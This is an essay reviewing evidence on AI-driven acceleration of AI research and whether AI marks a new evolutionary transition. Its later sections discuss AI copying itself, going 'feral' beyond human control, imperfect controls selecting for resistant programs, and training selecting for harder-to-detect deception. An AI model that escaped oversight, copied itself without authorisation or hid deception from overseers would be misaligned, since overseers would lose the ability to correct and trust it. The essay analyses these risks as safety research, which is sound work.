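METR found that the pace had doubled, which could be a single jump or the start of a continuing rise. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) acknowledges that, judging by released models alone, Anthropic's progress could be a single jump that came with Mythos. He thinks data from unreleased models rule that out, and estimates the current speed-up at about 1.9.

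The pace of progress could hold steady even while AI contributed more and more. As Cotra explains, easy ideas run out sooner when research goes faster. If AI made researchers ten times as productive and then improved no further, progress would gradually slow again. AI's help has to keep growing just to hold the pace at twice its old level, and it has to grow even faster for the pace to rise.

Outsiders may find it hard to tell which of these is happening. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, warns that it may be difficult to detect an intelligence explosion or rule one out in advance. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which presents METR's latest results, warns that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

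The most informative measurement would be how long each doubling in the efficiency of AI software takes, after allowing for any growth in chips and human staff. Suppose a doubling took ten months before AI began to help. A lasting one-time speed-up might give doublings of 10, 5, 5 and 5 months, while a compounding one might give 10, 5, 4 and 3.2 months. In both series the doubling time first halves, and the evidence from 2026 extends about that far. The series differ only from the third doubling onward.

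## Whether AI is a new major transition in evolution

AI has been speeding up AI research for only about two years, too short a time to show whether the acceleration will last. Some writers therefore look at the past four billion years or so. They place AI at the end of a series of turning points that includes the first replicators, complex cells, brains and language, and they expect the next step to be as important as the earlier ones and to come after a shorter gap.

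### Major transitions

The best-known series comes from *The Major Transitions in Evolution* (1995), by the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry. They looked for changes in how living things store and pass on information. In many of these changes, things that had reproduced independently could afterwards reproduce only as parts of a larger whole. *Early evolution without a tree of life* lists their eight transitions:

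1. From replicating molecules to replicating molecules in compartments
2. From independent replicators to chromosomes
3. From RNA to DNA and proteins
4. From prokaryotes (cells without a nucleus, such as bacteria) to eukaryotes (cells with one)
5. From asexual to sexual populations
6. From single cells to many-celled organisms
7. From solitary individuals to colonies
8. From primate groups to human societies

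The eukaryotic cell, which makes up all animals, plants and fungi, shows how such a change works. According to *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*, it most likely came from the union of a bacterium and an archaeon, a member of another ancient group of microbes. Each had been able to live and reproduce by itself. The bacterium's descendants are the mitochondria, which supply the cell with energy. They still divide and carry a little DNA, but they have lost most of their genes and can't live outside the cell. *A New Classification Framework to Understand Evolutionary Transitions in Individuality* explains that once such a transition is complete, selection acts on the whole and no longer on each part separately.

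Human societies don't fit this pattern. Language changed how people pass on information, but people still reproduce as individuals. Critics have therefore objected that the eight transitions don't belong on one list. Biologists now pay more attention to the ones that created new individuals.

Whether AI counts as a major transition depends on the standard applied. One standard is a new way to pass on information. AI meets it, because a trained neural network stores skills as numbers that a computer can copy exactly in minutes. Writing and printing met it too. A much harder standard is a new kind of individual, which would require AI to reproduce as a unit of selection, either by itself or together with people.

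The theory of major transitions doesn't imply that another one is due. *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution* notes that Maynard Smith and Szathmáry thought the past transitions could easily not have happened and that there might be no more. *Viruses and mobile elements as drivers of evolutionary transitions* stresses that new levels of life tend to join the old ones instead of replacing them. Bacteria, for example, are still everywhere, long after eukaryotes appeared.

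### Ladders with AI at the top

Other writers have described evolution as a series of levels, with AI as the natural next one. In *The Phenomenon of Science* (1977), the physicist and computer scientist Valentin Turchin described "metasystem transitions", in which a new system takes control of several older ones. Animals gained control of their position, which is movement, and then of their movements, which lets them respond to the world. Further levels of control produced reflexes, learning by association and human thought. Turchin defined culture as the control of thought. An AI that redesigned its own way of thinking would add another level.

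Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, set out a shorter sequence in a 2008 online debate with the economist Robin Hanson. Before the first replicator, nothing searched for better designs. Natural selection then began to search, extremely slowly. Brains searched much faster and with foresight, but they could not redesign themselves. A self-improving AI would be both the designer and the thing being designed.

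The physicist Max Tegmark divides life into three stages in his book *Life 3.0* (2017). Bacteria are Life 1.0, since evolution determines both their bodies and their behaviour. People are Life 2.0, because they can learn languages and professions but can't redesign their bodies much. Tegmark estimates that a person's brain connections store about 100 terabytes, compared with about a gigabyte in the DNA. Life 3.0 would also design its own hardware.

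These ladders all place AI next, but they are not independent evidence for it. Each measures something different (levels of control, ways of searching for designs, or how much of itself a living thing can redesign), and all three writers knew about computers when they chose what to measure. Yudkowsky's ladder is the most informative about speed because it includes a mechanism. But that mechanism is the one in Good's 1965 argument, and putting replicators and brains on the lower rungs makes the argument neither stronger nor weaker.

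### Whether the steps come faster

The eight major transitions did not come at a steadily increasing pace. Compartments, chromosomes and DNA came before modern kinds of cells, which existed at least 3.5 billion years ago, so those three transitions fit into the Earth's first billion years. Eukaryotes then took roughly another 1.5 billion years to appear.

The result also depends on which list of transitions is used. *Early evolution without a tree of life* presents two others. Nick Lane's ten great inventions of evolution include photosynthesis, sight and warm blood. Eugene Koonin's transitions include the origin of viruses and end with the main groups of animals, over 500 million years ago, so anyone extrapolating from his list would conclude that the transitions had stopped.

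Hanson avoided this problem by measuring economic growth instead of counting events. In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), he found that estimates of world output over two million years fit a few periods of steady growth, each far faster than the last. These are rounded figures:

| Growth mode | Time for the world economy to double |
|---|---|
| Hunting | 250,000 years |
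| Farming | 900 years |
| Industry | 15 years |

Output doubled about 280 times as fast under farming as under hunting, and about 60 times as fast under industry as under farming. If a new mode of growth brought a jump of similar size, the economy would double every three weeks to three months. Hanson thought the most likely cause of such a jump was machines that could replace human workers. Even three months is much shorter than the one-year doubling time that Binder calculates for robots and factories using existing methods.

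Two jumps are very little to extrapolate from, and the figures for prehistoric output are mostly guesses based on population. But Hanson's modes show that growth has sped up enormously before, so another jump would have precedent. The prediction based on them can also be checked, and as of 2026 the world economy still takes about two decades to double.

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor Ray Kurzweil plotted milestones from the origin of life to the personal computer. The horizontal axis shows how long ago each milestone occurred, and the vertical axis shows the time until the next one. Both axes are logarithmic, so each step multiplies the time by ten. The points lie close to a straight line running towards the present, and fifteen different lists plotted together show much the same pattern.

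One fault is that such lists include too many recent events. Kurzweil counts the computer and the personal computer as separate milestones, though they appeared only a few decades apart. He counts the Cambrian explosion, which lasted millions of years, as one. A historian in the year 3000 would probably treat the two kinds of computer as a single milestone.

The other fault is in the axes. Suppose someone picks one event from 10 years ago, one from 100, one from 1,000 and so on. The gap after each event (except the latest) is nine-tenths of its age, so the points form a straight line whatever the events are. A historian who chose events this way in 1500 would have drawn the same line, pointing to 1500. Evenly spaced events would produce a flat line, but any list that gets steadily denser towards the present will look roughly straight, and people remember recent events better. The writer Kevin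 Kelly made a similar point in his 2006 essay *The Singularity Is Always Near*.

Theodore Modis, a physicist who works on forecasting, had collected many of the lists that Kurzweil used. He objected that growth in nature looks exponential at first but levels off in an S-shaped curve. Both curves fit his milestones up to the mid-1990s. The exponential put the next milestone a little over a decade away, with others following quickly, while the S-curve put it nearly four decades away. Modis sees the lack of comparable milestones since then as evidence for the S-curve. Someone else could count today's AI as one of the missing milestones, so the answer again depends on who makes the list.

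A formula that fits solid data well can still give misleading predictions. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues found a formula that matched estimates of world population over two thousand years. Its growth exponent was about 2, as in Solomonoff's model, and it predicted that the population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. The population kept up with the formula until the 1990s, although the population growth rate had been falling since the late 1960s. The date has now passed, and a little over eight billion people are alive.

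### Evolvable AI

Szathmáry himself now thinks AI could bring a new major transition, for reasons that don't depend on a trend. In *Evolvable AI*, which appeared in the journal *PNAS* in April 2026, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry discuss AI systems that can undergo Darwinian evolution, with changes in their parts, their learning rules and the conditions of their use. They argue that such systems may soon emerge and could be a "Life 2.0". (Tegmark had already given that number to people.)

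Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, turn the basic conditions for evolution into five things to check about an AI system in use:

- Can it start new instances of itself?
- Do its prompts, memories, tools or code persist and pass to later versions?
- Does anything change them, such as fine-tuning or self-modification?
- Do some variants do better than others, for example on benchmarks or in a market?
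- Can it reach the outside world through browsers, cloud computers or robots?

An agent that rewrites its own memory and tools may already meet most of these criteria. People usually still start the new instances, which is why Müller and colleagues stress control over copying.

AI could evolve much faster than living things. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, an announcement from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, points out that AI can inherit acquired traits and improve by design instead of relying on chance mutations. Farmer and Belin predicted this for artificial organisms, and Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, calculated how much difference it makes in a simple model.

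Each generation in the model faces one of two conditions, and everyone who prepared for the wrong one leaves no offspring. If the first condition occurs 70% of the time, the lineage that grows fastest in the long run has 70% of its members prepare for it. A lineage that splits evenly grows about 8% less per generation. When the odds change, the population has to adapt in one of three ways:

- **Darwinian:** members never change, so the population has to wait for those with the right split to multiply. This can take arbitrarily long if they start out rare.
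- **Lamarckian:** members also learn, and pass on what they have learned.
- **Agent-directed:** members also create several variants of themselves, test them and keep the best.

If learning works well enough, agent-directed evolution is fastest and Darwinian evolution slowest. Testing more variants always speeds up evolution, but on hard problems the benefit approaches a ceiling. If the test rewards the wrong thing, the extra speed only brings the agents to the wrong behaviour sooner. Selection by the real environment can eventually correct this, but perhaps slowly.

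Müller and colleagues distinguish two settings for such evolution. In a breeder scenario, people decide what counts as success and control reproduction. In an ecosystem scenario, selection comes from an open environment and human control erodes. They expect cheating, parasitism and deception there, because these appear even in very simple systems such as Tierra. Such behaviour doesn't require high intelligence, as the rabies virus has no brain but evolved to manipulate the behaviour of mammals.

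They also warn that any imperfect attempt to control reproduction will select for whatever escapes it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Suppose a million programs double every day, and a clean-up tool then deletes 99% of them but misses one resistant variant and its descendants. After one day there are 20,000 ordinary programs and 2 resistant ones. After three days there are 8 of each, and after four there are 16 resistant programs and probably no ordinary ones. The tool looks extremely successful at first, but it is useless once only resistant programs remain. Müller and colleagues therefore want human control over AI reproduction to be complete.

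### Domesticated or feral

The debate began when Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that competition between AI developers would produce selfish systems. He reasoned that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, and that it may become a dominant force in AI development because competition weakens safety measures.

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich replied in *The Selfish Machine* that it matters who does the selecting. Wolves evolved under blind natural selection, but people bred dogs from them to be friendly and obedient. AI companies similarly keep the systems that please customers and regulators. Boudry and Friederich accept that AI could be very dangerous if it went "feral" and reproduced without human supervision.

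In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry counts the Darwin Gödel Machine, an evolvable AI system that rewrites itself, as a case of breeding because people chose the benchmarks that determine which agents have offspring. Müller and colleagues had objected that once a model's weights are public, anyone can copy and alter it, which looks more like ecology than breeding. Boudry answers that it is still breeding when many people do it, just as thousands of farmers with different preferences produced medieval crop varieties without anyone in charge.

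*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) also supports Boudry's position. It argues that AI is selected for usefulness and tends towards flattery rather than domination, so the greater danger is chatbots that confirm people's delusions.

Müller and colleagues think the comparison with pets and livestock is misleading. Breeding cows for milk and dogs for their coats made the animals no harder to control, but developers select AI for intelligence, which is largely what lets people control other animals. Boudry replies that chess programs have far surpassed people without becoming harder to control. This shows that skill need not bring a desire for power. But a chess program only chooses moves, while an agent that can write code and use computers has many more ways to get around its overseers, whatever its goal.

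*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) shows how selecting for one trait can change another. In the experiment, groups of twenty AI agents answered arithmetic questions for money. All used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions they received. When an agent went bankrupt, a new one replaced it, using an altered copy of the prompt from one of the five most profitable survivors. Agents earned 100 units for any answer. In one market they lost 500 for a wrong answer, and in the other they paid one unit for every token (a word or part of a word) they wrote. The agents were never told these rules and received no feedback.

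| Condition | Accuracy in round 1 | Accuracy in round 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers cost money | 37% | 94% |
| Tokens cost money | 37% | 10% |
| No payments, agents replaced at random | 38% | 67% |

In the second market, wrong answers earned nothing. Agents wrote about 310 tokens per answer at first, so they lost about 210 units a round and typically went bankrupt in the fifth round. Agents that wrote less lasted longer, but they skipped the intermediate steps the model needs to get the sum right. By the end, the average answer had fallen to 160 tokens. In eight of the ten runs, every surviving agent descended from a single founder.

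Boudry could fairly call this domestication, since people designed the market. The agents became careless but showed no sign of a drive to dominate. Yet the people who set the price did not ask for careless agents, and no agent planned to become careless. Harmful traits can therefore evolve well before AI goes feral, if they are linked to something people reward.

*PNAS* published a short version of Boudry's reply in July 2026, together with an answer. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue that breeding can go wrong because people can judge complex AI systems only by their behaviour, which makes rare catastrophic failures hard to find. If a system passes 10,000 tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still be about 3 in 10,000, or 300 failures a day at a million tasks a day. Müller and colleagues add that AI agents have already copied themselves in tests.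 This did not result from evolution, but it makes an ecosystem scenario possible. Since the worst outcome is the collapse of society, they think regulators should act before the danger is certain.

Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, responds that breeders also judged dogs by their behaviour for thousands of years without understanding genes. But one bad dog could do only limited harm, while a company may run millions of copies of one model, all with the same hidden fault. His argument that precaution also does harm is stronger. Opposition to nuclear power, for instance, led to more deaths from air pollution.

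Boudry also doubts that AI models deceive anyone for their own benefit. A deceptive moth's genes spread because its disguise works, whereas a model's future doesn't depend in this way on whether it fools a user. When developers notice deceptive behaviour, they train it out. This reply is weakened by the fact that training removes only the deception developers notice. Boudry accepts that imperfect attempts to wipe out feral AI would select for resistance. Imperfect attempts to train out deception could similarly select for deception that is harder to detect.

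If some AI went feral, Boudry expects a long arms race, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software. He points out that parasites almost never wipe out their hosts. But a parasite that kills all its hosts usually dies with them, and AI would face that limit only while it needed people to run power stations and computers. Müller and colleagues worry about competition as well as parasitism, since AI and people would use the same resources.

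Both sides consider blind evolution of AI dangerous and support a ban on releasing AI agents that copy themselves. They disagree mainly about how close such evolution is. On the evidence so far, Boudry is right that people still select the leading AI systems, but Müller and colleagues have the better argument that selection by people is not a reliable safeguard.

### Humans and AI as one individual

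AI might also become part of a new individual that includes people. Rainey and Hochberg (2025) argue in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* that growing dependence between the two could lead selection to act on them as a unit. They compare this to the origin of the eukaryotic cell. *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, 2025) describes a future in which people would supply reproduction and energy, and AI would handle information.

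A major transition requires more than human dependence on AI, since people depend on farms and language without forming a new organism with them. Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, gives a stricter test, under which the combination of human and AI must itself reproduce and pass its traits to its offspring. Those traits must also cause some combinations to leave more offspring than others.

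An experiment with bacteria shows how outside rules can bring this about. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (Rainey, 2023) describes sixty small wells that each started with equal numbers of red and green bacteria, a mixture that looks yellow. Every two days the researchers kept the thirty yellowest wells and used each to start two new ones. After 35 rounds the wells were still yellow. When the researchers chose wells at random instead, the green bacteria, which grow faster, took over every one. The selection rule made the two kinds of bacteria in each well succeed or fail together, even though they had no reason of their own to cooperate.

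A similar rule could join people and AI. Suppose a law required every child to receive a copy of the AI system that had learned from the child's parents. Families would then pass on human-AI pairs, and pairs that did well would leave more descendants. Rainey thinks this could happen easily, and worries that governments or religious groups might tamper with what children inherit.

Today's AI does not pass the test. One company's model serves millions of unrelated people, and a child's chatbot resembles the parents' chatbot no more than it resembles the neighbours'. Rainey's 2026 paper classes current systems as persistent AI that changes the conditions of human evolution but does not reproduce together with people. Selection on human-AI pairs would also be slow. A human generation takes about 25 years, and AI companies release new models every few months, so the AI would have changed greatly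 before selection had much effect on the pair.

Businesses might start evolving by natural selection sooner. They compete and differ from one another, but they don't normally reproduce. If a company stored its routines and knowledge in an AI system, someone could copy that system to a new place and hire new people to work with it. The new business would resemble its parent, and the market could select between such lineages in years instead of centuries.

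Rainey warns that people might not be in charge of the resulting individual. In the partnership that produced complex cells, the archaeon gave rise to the nucleus, which controls the cell, while the bacterium became the mitochondria, which supply its energy. Evolutionary theory doesn't guarantee that the partner who started the association will end up in control, so people could end up in the mitochondria's position. Hochberg is less worried, and notes that the parts lost some autonomy in past transitions but that the resulting forms of life were more complex and stable.

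Even a human-AI pair that passed Rainey's test might not have a single mind. In *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, Shi (2026) asks what further organisation the pair would need to count as one thinker. An ant colony, for example, reproduces as a unit, but this doesn't settle whether it thinks.

### A social intelligence explosion

In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) argue that every past leap in intelligence came from a new form of social organisation, not from better individual brains. Primates in larger groups tend to be more intelligent. Language let people build on what earlier generations had learned. Writing, law and bureaucracy then made institutions that held more knowledge than any one member. A Sumerian scribe could record grain deliveries without understanding the economy his records helped to run.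 Evans and colleagues expect neither a lone superhuman machine nor a population of feral programs.

Evans and colleagues see the same pattern in AI. Language models learn from what people have written to one another, and models that reason step by step often produce something like a debate between different lines of thought. When researchers strengthened this conversational style, the models became more accurate on hard problems. The style also became more common when training rewarded only correct answers. Evans and colleagues expect the next intelligence explosion to come from billions of people working with even more AI agents, with intelligence "growing like a city".

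OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem fits this description in part. Lo and Zhao recount that about 10,000 agents tried different approaches, shared what they found and built on promising results. They reached a solution in 88 hours and needed another 17 to check it formally. But one company directed all the agents towards one goal, so it would be just as reasonable to call them a single system with 10,000 parts, as Good's 1962 remark about closely communicating machines implies.

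The debates inside reasoning models raise the same difficulty. If one model can contain a society of viewpoints, then intelligence can be social in Evans and colleagues' sense and still belong to a single machine. Major transitions don't clearly favour many minds over one either, because a completed transition in individuality turns a group into an individual, as when free-living cells became parts of an animal. A society of AI agents could merge in the same way, for example if one developer's agents outcompeted the rest.

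The history of intelligence makes a social explosion plausible but can't rule out a single runaway system. Past leaps had to be social partly because nobody could enlarge a brain or copy its contents into another one, whereas engineers can enlarge an AI model and copy it. Evans and colleagues are right that planning only for a lone machine would leave people unprepared for problems between many agents, and they propose institutions in which AI systems check one another, as courts and governments do. But a plan that covered only societies of agents would not prepare people for a single runaway system.

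A social explosion could also be as fast as one driven by Good's single machine, provided the agents can improve without people. The growth equations already describe a workforce of artificial researchers, and they give the same result whether those researchers are separate minds or parts of one. But if each round of improvement has to wait for human decisions, that wait sets a minimum length for the cycle, and by Ord's theorem ability can't become infinite at a finite date.
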